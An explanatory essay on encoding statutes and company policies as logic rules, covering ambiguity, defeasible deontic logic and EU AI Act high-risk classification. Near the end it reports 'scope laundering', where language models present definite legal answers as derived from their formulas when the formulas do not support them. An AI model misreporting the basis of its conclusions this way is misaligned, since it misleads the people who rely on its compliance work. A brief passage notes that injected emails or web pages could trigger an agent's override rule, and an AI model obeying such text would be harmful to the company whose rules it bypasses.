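Lists that only give examples are easy to encode wrongly. To decide whether someone authorised another person's copyright infringement, an Australian court must consider matters that "include" the person's power to prevent it, the relationship between the two people, and any reasonable steps to avoid it. The court may consider other matters too, so an encoder who writes only three atoms has closed a list that the legislature left open. The encoding needs a fourth atom for anything else that is relevant. The AI Act's recital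 on training computation is open in the same way.

A word can also look ordinary but have a special meaning because another provision defines it. "Provider" in the AI Act, for example, can include a company that paid someone else to develop the system. Witt and colleagues found that nearly every section of the Copyright Act depends on the definitions in section 10. They recommend drawing up a "rule map", a table that shows which definitions and other statutes each section relies on. This kind of ambiguity is the easiest to settle because looking up the definition is normally enough, whereas there is no definition to look up for what a badly placed "unless" applies to.

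### A missing comma in Maine

Maine's overtime law requires employers to pay one and a half times the regular rate for hours beyond forty a week. It used to exempt "canning, processing, preserving, freezing, drying, marketing, storing, packing for shipment or distribution of" certain foods. Drivers for Oakhurst Dairy delivered perishable food but did not pack it. Whether the company owed them overtime depended on whether "distribution" was a separate item in the list or only one of the purposes of packing. Leaving out the undisputed activities, the two readings are:

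```
Dairy:    PacksForShipment or Distributes           ⇒ Exempt
Drivers:  PacksForShipment or PacksForDistribution  ⇒ Exempt
```

A comma after "shipment" would have settled *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017) for the dairy, but Maine's drafting manual tells drafters to leave that comma out. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, went through both sides' arguments at length in its decision. The dairy argued that "shipment" and "distribution" are synonyms, so "distribution" would be redundant if it only described packing. The dairy added that lists normally have a conjunction before the last item, and the only "or" here comes before "distribution".

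The drivers answered that "shipment" and "distribution" are not synonyms, because a company ships goods through an outside carrier and distributes them itself. Every activity that is certainly exempt ends in "-ing", while "distribution" has the same form as "shipment". This suggests that both words depend on "packing for". The manual also warns drafters to take care when an item in the series has a modifier.

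The court found the text inconclusive and looked at the purpose and history of the exemption, which didn't settle the question either. The dairy said the purpose was to keep food from spoiling. The judges replied that an overtime rule might tempt an employer to delay packing, but that a delivery takes the same time whatever the driver earns. An earlier Maine statute had clearly listed "distributing" as a separate activity, and the legislature changed that wording when it wrote the overtime exemption.

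The drivers won because of a rule of Maine law that courts should interpret unclear wage statutes liberally, to further their purpose of protecting workers. Even an encoder with a perfect command of English could not have found this answer in the sentence. The encoder's own certainty would not have helped either, since the district judge had held that the legislature unambiguously meant the dairy's reading.

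The drivers had sought more than $10 million and settled for $5 million, according to AP's *drivers and oxford comma come up big in lawsuit settlement*. Bloomberg Law's *Oakhurst Dairy's $5M Settlement Driven by Grammar Rules* (2018) puts the number of drivers at 127, or about $39,000 each before any legal fees. Maine amended the exemption after the case, the broadcaster SBS reports. The current text, on the Maine Legislature's *Minimum Wage; Overtime Rate* page, separates the activities with semicolons and ends with "packing for shipment; or distributing of". Distribution is now plainly exempt, so payroll software that encoded the court's reading would give the wrong answer for drivers today.

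### One rule for an agent, two readings

Policies for AI agents also contain ambiguous sentences. Suppose a company tells an agent with access to its files: "Do not share records with contractors or partners unless they have signed the agreement and legal has approved." The exception may cover both groups or only partners, the group named just before it. The "or" is clear, because a ban on sharing with contractors or partners bans sharing with either.

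```
Exception covers both
  Contractor                 ⇒ O ¬Share
  Partner                    ⇒ O ¬Share
  Signed, Approved           ⇒ P Share

Exception covers partners only
  Contractor                 ⇒ O ¬Share
  Partner                    ⇒ O ¬Share
  Partner, Signed, Approved  ⇒ P Share
```

The encodings differ by one atom in the last line. If each recipient is either a contractor or a partner, there are eight possible situations.

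| Recipient | Signed | Legal approved | Exception covers both | Exception covers partners only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Contractor | Yes | No | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Contractor | No | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Contractor | No | No | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Partner | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Partner | Yes | No | Forbidden | Forbidden |
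| Partner | No | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Partner | No | No | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The verdicts differ only for a contractor who has signed and whom legal has approved. A tester would naturally check that the agent sends records to an approved partner and refuses a contractor who hasn't signed, but both encodings pass those tests. They also pass the five others that leave out the signed, approved contractor, so a tester could run seven of the eight situations and still not know which rule the company has. Someone who picks four of the eight at random has an even chance of missing the one that matters. It is better to write down both readings first and then look for a case where they disagree, which a solver can do automatically for larger rules.

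The table leaves out two problems. A consultancy might be both a contractor and a partner. On the partners-only reading, the ban on contractors has no exception, so the agent should refuse. The second encoding would release the records anyway, because in this logic the permission for partners blocks both bans. To prevent this, the encoder would have to rank the ban on contractors above the permission. The sentence also doesn't specify whether legal has to approve the recipient, the signed agreement or the particular transfer, and a program would need different evidence for each.

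### How many ambiguities readers find

Massey and colleagues ran their study in a graduate course on privacy technology, policy and law at the Georgia Institute of Technology. After a tutorial on six types of ambiguity, seventeen students had 50 minutes to mark up 104 lines of the health-record rules. They noted the line and type of each ambiguity and whether the drafter seemed to intend it. They also judged whether engineers should be able to build software that complies with each of the 23 paragraphs.

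On average, a student found 33.47 ambiguities, or about one in every three lines. This count is based on a broad definition that includes vague wording and missing detail, which account for almost 19 of the 33. The other 14 or so are ambiguities in the narrower sense, with distinct readings to choose between, and nearly half of these concern unclear references.

The students agreed only weakly on the number and type of ambiguities in each paragraph (0.32, where 0 is chance level). Their agreement was close to chance on whether a paragraph was ambiguous at all (0.04) and indistinguishable from chance on whether engineers could implement it (0.005). Their backgrounds seem to have affected what they marked. Students interested mainly in policy or business marked 4.4 times as many ambiguous words as the technologists, while the technologists marked 1.8 times as many places with missing detail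 as they did.

Fatigue and the time limit probably explain part of this. One student marked 55 ambiguities in the first eleven paragraphs and none in the other twelve. The participants were students working on one section of one regulation, so the rate of one in three lines may not hold for practising lawyers or for the AI Act.

Massey and colleagues declined to score the answers against an expert's list because, in their view, a sentence that confuses a reader is ambiguous for that reader. That is reasonable for a study of readers, but an encoder only needs to know whether two readings ever lead to different verdicts. If they don't, the encoder can pick either one. The study also gives a good reason for several people to search a text separately and combine their lists. The researchers had examined the section many times while preparing the study, yet the students found several subtle ambiguities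 the researchers had missed.

The students accepted a paragraph as implementable 216 times, and in 104 of those cases the student had also marked an unintended ambiguity in it. An engineer who accepts such a paragraph will settle the ambiguity while writing the code, perhaps without noticing.

### Three encoders and one statute

Witt and colleagues tested what happens when different people encode the same text. Their three participants were legally trained research assistants who had already worked together on encoding projects. In the first week, each encoded four exceptions in the Australian Copyright Act that allow fair dealing with a work for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. They wrote in Turnip, a programming language for defeasible deontic logic, had up to seven and a half hours, and could not talk to each other.

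In the second week, the encoders worked on three other sections, on what copyright is, which works have it, and what infringes it. They first met for two hours and drew up a shared file of atoms, then worked separately as before. Witt and colleagues measured similarity as the number of atoms or rules two encoders had in common, divided by the average number the two had written.

| Average similarity between encoders | Week 1, separate atoms | Week 2, agreed atoms |
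|---|---|---|
| Atoms as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms after clean-up | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules after clean-up | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The paper's introduction presents the increase from 4.27% to 57.64% as a rise in the similarity of rules, but the figures measure the similarity of atoms. The rules hardly matched in either week until the researchers cleaned them up by standardising capital letters and tenses, dropping words like "the", and repairing rules that would not run. The clean-up alone raised the similarity of atoms in the first week from 4% to 40%, which means that much of the original disagreement was about spelling. Even after the clean-up, fewer than two rules in five matched.

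The experiment can't show how much the meeting helped. Witt and colleagues gave the encoders different provisions each week so that they wouldn't simply get used to the text, but the second set may have been easier to encode alike. With three participants, one unusual encoder can shift every average. The main measure also counts shared atoms, and encoders who have just agreed on a list of atoms at the meeting will share them whether or not they understand the statute in the same way.

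The more serious difficulty is that the measure compares code, not meaning. For example, the exclusive right to rent out sound recordings does not extend to computer programs. One encoder wrote this as a single rule with the condition "not a computer program". Another wrote a general rule, a second rule for computer programs, and a statement that the second defeats the first. Witt and colleagues consider both encodings technically sound, but the measure counts them as different.

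Some differences between encodings look small but change the meaning. The Act lists matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard when judging whether a use for research or study is fair. Two encoders wrote these as obligations and the third wrote them as plain atoms, so the third encoding contains no duty to consider them. The encoders also disagreed on the phrase "research or study", which one made a single atom and another split into eight according to who had produced the work and for what. An Australian court once considered research and study separately, so the single atom could hide a distinction that a later case depends on.

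A blog post on the conference talk about this work, *ICAIL 2021*, argues that the researchers should have controlled for interpretation. They could have told the encoders how the finished rules should behave, but not how to write the code, and then tested each encoding against that behaviour. Without this step, nobody can tell whether three people understood the statute differently or programmed it differently. Even if the chosen interpretation later turned out to be wrong, the experiment would still measure how well people turn a known meaning into code.

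The article that followed gives a partial answer, a procedure that Witt and colleagues call "legal alignment". The encoder reads the provision, first by itself and then in the context of the whole Act and related law, and then considers the purpose of the legislation. If the meaning is still unclear, the encoder turns to the conventions that courts use. The encoder then returns to the text before writing code. The last step is to test the code on examples from sources such as court decisions, which is close to what the blog post asks for. Some procedure of this kind is needed for a statute already in force, because the encoder isn't given an intended reading and has to produce one.

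The reply would be stronger if the experiment had followed this order. Its participants encoded the provisions without the case law, and the research team did the alignment afterwards with only preliminary tests. The objection therefore still applies to the similarity figures, but not to the procedure. The blog post's advice is easy to follow for a company's own policy, because the company can usually ask the person who wrote the rule what the rule should do in a given case.

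*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes a later experiment on largely the same sections that gave encoders much more guidance. Eight law students in Dhaka, in two groups of four, learned to build atoms from fixed sentence patterns, such as subject, predicate and object. While the researchers trained and monitored them, the two groups' rules were 86.7% alike as written. When the groups worked on other sections without supervision, similarity fell to 18.05%, or 37.5% after the researchers matched rules that were worded differently but meant the same thing. The sections changed between the two stages here as well, and supervised groups may converge on their supervisors' interpretation. Still, the drop suggests that a shared method for naming things is not enough to make encoders interpret the law the same way.

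### When readers choose between two meanings

Much larger groups of readers agree fairly well when they face a concrete question. *Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez, 2025) studied linguistic canons, the conventions courts use to interpret wording, such as the ones the dairy and its drivers cited. It used 180 real disputes in which a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text and relied on one canon over another. For these disputes, 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers read the disputed words and the facts, then answered whether the text covered those facts.

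About three-quarters of participants converged on one reading, and in four cases out of five it was the reading the court had chosen. Lawyers and non-lawyers mostly agreed. Massey and colleagues seemed to find the opposite, but their students had to search a text for problems with no particular case in mind, whereas Martínez's participants had the facts of a dispute and two possible answers. It is therefore more useful for an encoder to ask colleagues whether an approved contractor may receive the records than whether the sentence is ambiguous.

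The three-quarters figure probably overstates how often readers would agree on the provisions that encoders find difficult. Martínez chose cases in which a judge had called the text clear, and warns that cases in which courts found ambiguity could produce quite different results. Even at 75% agreement, disagreements accumulate when a provision has several ambiguities. If it has five independent ones, and a reader has a 75% chance of taking the majority view of each, fewer than one reader in four will take the majority view of all five.

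The canons are not equally useful. Under the rule of the last antecedent, a modifier applies to the nearest item in a list, so the exception in the records rule would cover only partners. Under the competing series-qualifier canon, the modifier applies to the whole list. Martínez found that the last-antecedent rule did not consistently match how people read the disputed texts, and neither did *ejusdem generis*, which limits a general phrase at the end of a list to things like the items before it. Earlier research found that ordinary readers tend to apply a modifier to the whole list, so most people would probably let the approved contractor have the records.

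The same grammar can be read differently when the words change. If "competitors" replaces "contractors" in the records rule, it becomes natural to think that the company would never share with them, even with a signed agreement. Martínez quotes a similar observation by US Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito, that such cases may have more to do with common understanding than with syntax. An encoder should therefore treat a canon as one piece of evidence about the reading, rather than write a program that applies it to every list.

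Martínez gave the same disputes to several language models, which are now some generations old. The best of them matched the majority of lawyers in 140 of the 180 cases, about as often as the judges did. The models' answers also varied far less than people's. Martínez tested one model repeatedly, and it gave the same answer to a question more than 95% of the time, even at the highest randomness setting. Getting the same answer from a model ten times is therefore poor evidence that a text has only one reading.

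### Agents under an ambiguous returns policy

Agents that handle a whole conversation are much less consistent. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built a test from Amazon's public returns policy, which governs real purchases. Under one clause, returned items should be unused, with tags attached, hygiene seals intact and the original packaging, but the clause doesn't specify whether a missing tag rules out the return or only reduces the refund.

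Borkakoty and colleagues wrote 40 return requests whose outcome depends on at least one such ambiguity, and paired each with ten simulated customers. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and the open models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B each played the service agent in all 400 scenarios. Their options included a full or partial refund, a replacement, a refusal, and a transfer to a human.

All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of the scenarios, and each reached a different one in 13.3%. The researchers ran each model three times on part of the set. Two runs of the same model agreed least often for gpt-oss-120b, at 28.6%, and most often for GPT-4.1, at 69.5%. Pairs of different models are a fairer comparison with these figures than the 4.2%, since four models would agree less often than two runs by chance alone. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 agreed in 21.1% of cases, and GPT-4.1 and Qwen in 41.7%. Some of the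 variation comes from the simulated customer, another language model whose replies change from run to run.

Under the same policy, agents told to be "direct" refused requests most often and those told to be "very helpful" refused least often, in all four models. The tone of the prompt therefore helped determine what an unclear clause meant in practice. For clauses that combine several conditions, Borkakoty and colleagues found the widest gap between how well the policy supported what the agent said during the conversation and how well it supported the final decision.

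In a further test on 80 scenarios, the researchers gave the agents a version of the policy with the ambiguities resolved. A language model acting as judge gave the agents higher average ratings on every dimension, with policy adherence up by 0.26 on a five-point scale. This suggests that agents can follow a settled reading once somebody supplies it, though it doesn't establish that the agents now agreed with each other.

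Stronger models may well behave more consistently, but that would not make their choices right. Two people who saw only the requests and the policy also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible. When the policy supports both a refund and a refusal, the company has to decide which it wants.

### Recording the choice

Witt and colleagues had their encoders put an asterisk in the description of any atom that needs human interpretation, and acknowledged that a more robust method would be desirable. An asterisk tells a reviewer that a question exists but not which answers the encoder considered. A short log entry for each ambiguity can do both. For the records rule it might look like this:

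| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | "unless they have signed the agreement and legal has approved", policy of 1 December |
| Readings | Exception covers contractors and partners; exception covers partners only |
| Case that separates them | A contractor who has signed and whom legal has approved |
| Choice | Partners only, until legal decides |
| Ground | No definition or earlier decision found; a leak is harder to undo than a delay |
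| Who may decide | Head of legal, who owns the policy |

The entry needs a field for the ground of the reading because grounds differ in strength. A definition in the same law or a binding court decision normally settles the question. Official guidance, the purpose of the provision and a canon of construction are weaker. An encoder's guess about which mistake would do less harm, as in this entry, justifies only a temporary choice. In *O'Connor*, the entry would have cited Maine's rule on wage statutes, so a reviewer could have seen at once that the reading did not rest on grammar. The log also needs the version of the text, because the legislature's amendment made the court's reading in *O'Connor* obsolete.

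People disagree about who has the authority to decide what a law means. Witt and colleagues stress that under Australia's constitution only the courts can conclusively interpret a statute, so any encoding is one interpretation among others. *ICAIL 2021* replies that officials and citizens apply laws all the time without asking a court, and that an interpretation everyone agrees on is authoritative enough. The owner of a company policy can settle its meaning with an email and rewrite the sentence at the same time. A company can't settle a statute's meaning this way, because the other party may not share its interpretation. Oakhurst Dairy relied on its own interpretation and paid $5 million. An encoder working on the AI Act can record which reading the company follows and why, but the entry should stay open until a regulator or court has addressed the point.

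Meanwhile, the program can apply both readings, return a verdict where they agree, and pass the remaining cases to the person named in the log. For the records rule, the program can decide seven of the eight situations immediately, and legal has to answer a question about the approved contractor.

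## Encoding exceptions, stated and unstated

After settling what a rule means, an encoder has to handle its exceptions, both stated and unstated, because a program applies a rule to every case that meets its conditions. Drafters mark many exceptions with words like "unless", "except" or "by derogation from". Others are implicit exceptions, cases that competent readers exclude although the text does not say so.

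### Why a plain "if, then" contradicts itself

Article 6 of the AI Act determines which systems are high-risk. Paragraph 2 covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment. Paragraph 3 exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Encoding each paragraph as a plain "if, then" rule gives two formulas. The arrow → in them is classical implication, which allows no exceptions.

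```
AnnexIII              → HighRisk
AnnexIII, ExemptTask  → ¬HighRisk
```

Both lines apply to a program that converts CVs into a standard layout for a recruiter, because recruitment is an Annex III use and changing a layout is a narrow procedural task. The program is therefore classified as both high-risk and not high-risk.

In classical logic this makes every other answer unreliable too, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Since the program is high-risk, the sentence "the program is high-risk or its provider owes a billion euros" is true. Since the program is also not high-risk, the second half must be true, so the provider owes a billion euros. Likewise, if the rules and facts given to a solver contradict each other, they can't all be true together with the claim that no violation occurred, so the solver confirms any violation a user asks about.

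The encoder can repair the first line by adding the exception to its conditions, giving `AnnexIII, ¬ExemptTask → HighRisk`. But each further exception requires another edit to the same line. The formula also becomes harder to compare with the Act, which states the general rule and the exemption in separate paragraphs.

Lawniczak (2025), in *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning*, tried another repair while encoding parts of the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing definitions and checking proofs about them. The draft bans police from using real-time biometric identification, such as live face recognition, in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of a few listed objectives. Lawniczak wrote one implication for systems under the ban and another for systems under the exception, so that no system would meet both conditions. In successful tests,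 Isabelle proved that the ban applied to a system that the police didn't strictly need for a targeted search, and found a counterexample to the ban when they did need it.

The encoding still has a gap that these tests could not reveal. The implication for banned systems applies only to systems that serve a listed objective without being strictly necessary for it. If the police used face recognition for an unlisted purpose, such as finding people with unpaid parking fines, neither implication would apply and the program would not ban it, although the article plainly does. A general rule with separate exceptions avoids this, because every case outside the exceptions stays under the rule. Lawniczak recommends that approach for future work, in a logic where new information can overturn an earlier conclusion.

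### Defeasible rules and priorities

Defeasible deontic logic, a logic of this kind, combines operators for obligation and permission with rules that other rules can defeat. Cristani and colleagues use a version with four building blocks.

| Building block | Written | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | A → B | If A holds, B holds |
| Defeasible rule | A ⇒ B | If A holds, B holds unless something defeats it |
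| Defeater | A ⇝ B | If A holds, it can block the conclusion "not B", but it can't establish B |
| Priority | Rule 1 > Rule 2 | If both apply and conflict, Rule 1 wins |

To decide whether a conclusion holds, the program goes through these steps:

1. If the record contains the conclusion as a fact, accept it. If the record contains its opposite, reject it.
2. Look for a strict or defeasible rule that supports the conclusion and whose conditions all hold. If none exists, reject the conclusion.
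3. Collect the rules against the conclusion whose conditions hold, including defeaters.
4. Accept the conclusion only if each of these opposing rules loses to an applicable rule on the conclusion's side.

In the last step, different supporting rules may override different opposing rules, so no single rule has to override them all. If two rules conflict and the encoder has given neither priority, the program proves neither conclusion. This is much better than a contradiction, because the rest of the program still works, but it can mislead the user. If the encoder forgot to set a priority and the software displays "not proved to be high-risk" as "not high-risk", an AI system will appear exempt because of the omission.

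### Article 6(3): an exception to an exception

The exemption in Article 6(3) has an exception of its own, as the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page shows. An Annex III system is exempt if it is meant for one of four kinds of task: a narrow procedural task, improving the result of finished human work, detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or preparing for an assessment. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk. In EU law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their likely performance at work. The whole scheme takes three rules and two priorities:

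```
Default:    AnnexIII              ⇒ HighRisk
Exemption:  AnnexIII, ExemptTask  ⇒ ¬HighRisk
Profiling:  AnnexIII, Profiles    ⇒ HighRisk

Exemption > Default
Profiling > Exemption
```

The priorities come from the wording. The exemption opens with "By derogation from paragraph 2", so it takes priority over the default. The sentence on profiling begins "Notwithstanding the first subparagraph", so it takes priority over the exemption.

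Suppose a provider sells a recruitment tool that copies candidates' qualifications into a table and estimates from their job history how long each is likely to stay. A recruiter then decides whom to interview. The provider describes the tool's work as a preparatory task, but the estimate is profiling.

| Rule | Do its conditions hold? | It supports | It loses to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Yes | High-risk | Exemption |
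| Exemption | Yes | Not high-risk | Profiling |
| Profiling | Yes | High-risk | No rule |

The program first tries to prove that the tool is high-risk. The default and profiling rules support this conclusion. The only rule against it is the exemption, which the profiling rule overrides, so the proof succeeds. The program then tries to prove that the tool is not high-risk. The exemption supports this, but no rule overrides the profiling rule, so the proof fails.

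Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't change a system's classification, even when a human makes every decision, but it can help to show that a task is preparatory. An encoder should therefore not add a condition like `HumanDecides` to the exemption.

The provider might also sell the table and the estimate as two modules and run the rules on each, which would make the table look exempt. But the draft guidelines treat components that together influence a decision about a person as one system, including AI agents that work through linked actions. The atoms must describe the combined system, or a provider could escape the rule by splitting its product.

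The atom `ExemptTask` needs one rule for each of the four tasks. The Commission can add, change or delete tasks on the list, and with separate rules a new task would need only one new line. The reference page *Article 6(1)* still shows the four tasks and the profiling exception after the July 2026 amendment to the Act, so the amendment left the list unchanged. Separate rules also let any one task suffice, as the draft guidelines do. A stricter reader could argue that the provider must show separately that the system poses no significant risk, which would add a condition to the exemption.

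### When the record doesn't mention profiling

If nobody fills in the profiling field, a rule engine that treats missing facts as false (the closed-world assumption) will not apply the profiling rule. The exemption then conflicts only with the default, which it overrides, so the program returns "not high-risk". The provider may skip the duties on risk management, accuracy and logging, even though the tool is the same.

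The closed-world assumption, which treats anything not recorded as false, suits complete records such as a train timetable, where an unlisted train doesn't run. Compliance records are rarely complete. Under Article 6(4), providers who think their system is exempt assess it themselves and document the result before putting it on the market, so an empty field may mean only that nobody assessed the system.

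An encoder can fix this by making the exemption depend on proof that the system doesn't profile, or by adding a defeater that blocks the exemption while it is unknown whether the system does.

```
Proof required:  AnnexIII, ExemptTask, ¬Profiles ⇒ ¬HighRisk
Open question:   ProfilingNotAssessed            ⇝ HighRisk
```

The `¬Profiles` in the first line counts as true only if the record or another rule establishes it, so somebody has to enter "no profiling" and take responsibility for that entry. The second line needs an extra step that turns an empty field into the atom `ProfilingNotAssessed`.

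| Profiling field | Original three rules | Proof required | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| No | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| Empty | Not high-risk | High-risk | No verdict |

For a provider checking its own product, requiring proof of an exemption seems the better choice. The draft guidelines expect the provider to demonstrate that an exemption applies, and a false "high-risk" result is a less serious error than missing the duties. An auditor might prefer "no verdict", because it shows which question the provider never answered.

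In the logic used by Cristani and colleagues, a condition such as "there is no duty to keep this file" is true whenever the program fails to derive the duty. If someone encoding the AI Act forgot its rule on keeping logs for at least six months, a clean-up program using this condition would allow the logs to be deleted.

### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

Cristani and colleagues give an example of an implicit exception. A rule forbids running in a quiet area, and the encoder assumes it doesn't concern people who can't run, such as wheelchair users. The program won't apply that exception unless the encoder writes it down.

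Wheelchair users never run, so they comply with `QuietArea ⇒ O ¬Run`, but an encoder can still put them in breach when rewriting the rule or choosing its evidence. If "no running" becomes "everyone must walk", every wheelchair user is in breach. If the evidence for `Run` is a camera that flags anyone moving faster than eight kilometres an hour, a wheelchair user going downhill can be in breach too. Tests with people on foot would not reveal either mistake.

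Emergencies are a harder case. If a nurse runs to a patient whose heart has stopped, the evidence that the nurse ran is correct. Most people would still say the rule wasn't meant for this, and no hospital would discipline the nurse.

Other laws create more unstated exceptions. The company policy on sharing records with contractors doesn't mention court orders, but a court can order the company to hand records to a contractor. Under the maxims lawyers use for such conflicts, higher law prevails over lower, later over earlier, and specific over general. An encoder can turn each maxim into a priority between rules. The maxims can also conflict, as when a later general law contradicts an earlier specific one, and then a person has to decide which maxim takes priority.

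Cristani and colleagues recommend spending more time on encoding from observation and possibly giving the job to particular team members. That should catch the common cases, but because of open texture, no list of exceptions will ever be complete. Exceptions also need their own exceptions, since the nurse may run, but perhaps not with a tray of needles through a crowded corridor. Each addition uses new general words, such as "emergency" and "crowded", which raise the same questions.

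The encoder therefore has to choose what the program does with cases outside the list.

A general override adds one high-priority rule, such as `ExceptionalCase ⇒ P Run`, and a person supplies the atom `ExceptionalCase`. This comes closest to how people already apply the rule. But if anyone may invoke the override, it can replace the rule entirely. For an AI agent, "anyone" includes whoever wrote the emails and web pages it reads, so the atom should come from a named person through a separate channel.

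A program that defaults to human review can send a case to a person only if something in the record marks it as unusual, such as an empty field, two conflicting rules without a priority, or a type of event that the program has no atom for. The wheelchair user's case has none of these. The speed is on record and the rule applies, so the program returns "violated" without sending the case to review. The review process therefore also needs a way for the person affected to object.

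Strict application enforces the rule as written, so it is predictable and two auditors will get the same verdict. It makes sense when a wrong refusal does little harm or when attackers often use excuses, as with releasing passwords.

If a program reviews logs after the fact, strict application followed by human review works well, because a wrong "violated" takes a few minutes to correct. If the program blocks actions before they happen, a missing exception can do immediate harm, so the encoder has more reason to provide an override.

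Encoders and language models can also make an exception too broad. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) reports that a model drafting rules from the EU's data-protection law turned one factor that counts against free consent into a condition that always rules it out.

### How much contracts leave unstated

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often legal conclusions that look valid depend on something the text doesn't state. It starts from ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a contract passage with a statement about it, and a label records whether the passage entails the statement, contradicts it or does neither.

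The original labels reflect how people ordinarily interpret contracts. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples under strict logic, where a passage entails a statement only if the statement must be true whenever the passage is, and contradicts it only if the two cannot both be true. All other examples are neutral.

| Change of label | Examples |
|---|---|
| Entailed to neutral | 71 |
| Contradicted to neutral | 18 |
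| Neutral to entailed | 14 |
| Neutral to contradicted | 4 |
| Entailed to contradicted | 1 |
| Contradicted to entailed | 1 |

Of the 400 labels, 109 changed, 89 of them to neutral. One contract limits the recipient to using information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The statement to check was that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement. Most readers would accept this statement, but accepting it requires assuming that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Without that assumption, the label is neutral.

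Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, or 0.627 after correction for chance. They mostly disagreed about whether a statement was entailed or neutral, and a logician settled those cases. For example, one contract covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded", and the statement was that confidential information may include information conveyed verbally. The annotation treats the statement as neutral, because inferring it requires the assumption that speaking is a way of disclosing. Someone could fairly reply that this is part of what the words mean. Strict logic doesn't settle which inferences follow from the meaning of a word and which need an added assumption, and even people trained in formal reasoning disagreed about this.

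Wang and colleagues then added variants of the neutral examples in which the statement no longer needed the missing assumption, bringing the set to 610. They tested five language models, each of which answered directly from the text. Each model also translated the passage and the statement into formulas, with instructions to state the assumptions that the contract's context supplies. The solver Z3 derived an answer from those formulas, and the model separately reported its own answer based on them. The table gives the share of correct labels.

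| Model | Direct answer | Model applies its formulas | Solver applies the formulas | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

The models and the solver made opposite mistakes. When the models answered directly, they labelled neutral statements as entailed in 12% to 30% of all examples, because they added the missing assumptions. Using the solver reduced this error to between 1% and 13%. But the solver labelled entailed statements as neutral in 5% to 27% of examples, compared with 1% to 10% for direct answers, because the formulas lacked something the conclusion needed.

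The solver can't protect against an assumption that the model writes into the formulas. One passage required a party to return materials within a number of days that the contract left blank. In its translation, the model added permissions and clauses that survive the end of the contract. None of these were in the passage, but the solver accepted them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy, but their figures clearly support this only for Claude. For the other four models, applying their own formulas raised or lowered accuracy by at most about four points compared with answering directly. With the structured instructions but no formulas, all five models did worse than when they answered directly.

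Wang and colleagues describe a more worrying problem for encoders, which they call "scope laundering". A model reports a definite answer as if it came from the formulas, but running the formulas gives a neutral result. This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen after excluding unusable code. Models much less often missed a definite answer that the formulas supported (0.7% to 4.4%). Claude scored higher when it interpreted its formulas than when the solver ran them, presumably because it could fall back on the text where the formulas were incomplete. That helps on a test but not in compliance work, where the company keeps the formulas and reruns them next year without the model's corrections.

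The set is small and comes from one type of contract. The paper's label totals add up to 500, which matches neither the 400 relabelled examples nor the 610 in the final set. Newer models will probably make fewer code errors, since Claude could already repair all of its own within three attempts. They probably won't reduce the annotators' disagreement, because it concerns which assumptions a reader may make.

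Wang and colleagues propose, but did not test, a way to use the solver's neutral answers. The solver would search for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the answer, and a lawyer would accept or reject them. For the contract above, the lawyer would decide whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. This would also work for unstated exceptions, as long as someone has already thought of the exception. For example, contracts are normally understood not to require illegal conduct, although few state this. Until a lawyer approved that exception, a strict solver would hold a witness to a non-disclosure agreement even when a court had ordered the witness to testify.

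### Duties that arise after a breach

When an exception holds, the rule doesn't apply, so nobody has broken it. Some rules, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only because somebody has broken another rule. In the standard example, from Prakken and Sergot (1996), a cottage must not have a fence or a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. Wiles uses this example to show a limit of his own implementation.

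Suppose the cottage has a dog. The general rule forbids a fence, and the second rule requires one. Any sensible reader would conclude that the owner is in breach and must now put up a fence and a sign. In a logic that treats all duties alike, the two duties can't both be met. Wiles's program can't yet derive further duties in this situation.

In defeasible deontic logic, an encoder can split the general rule into two bans and let the fence duty override only the ban on fences:

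```
NoDog:    ⇒ O ¬Dog
NoFence:  ⇒ O ¬Fence
Fence:    Dog ⇒ O Fence
Sign:     Dog ⇒ O Sign

Fence > NoFence
```

The ban on dogs stays in force, so the program reports a breach and two new duties. If an encoder mistakes the second rule for an exception and writes `Dog ⇒ P Dog`, the program would no longer report the breach. This encoding would be right only for a real exception, such as one allowing guide dogs.

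Lawniczak tested a similar situation from the draft AI Act. High-risk systems must comply with the requirements. The provider must inform the authorities if a system doesn't comply, and must not inform them if it does. The system in the test doesn't comply. Using standard deontic logic, the most widely studied deontic logic, an automatic prover derived both a duty to inform the authorities and a duty not to. From that contradiction it also proved that the AI system had a duty to kill everyone, a statement Lawniczak had added as a test.

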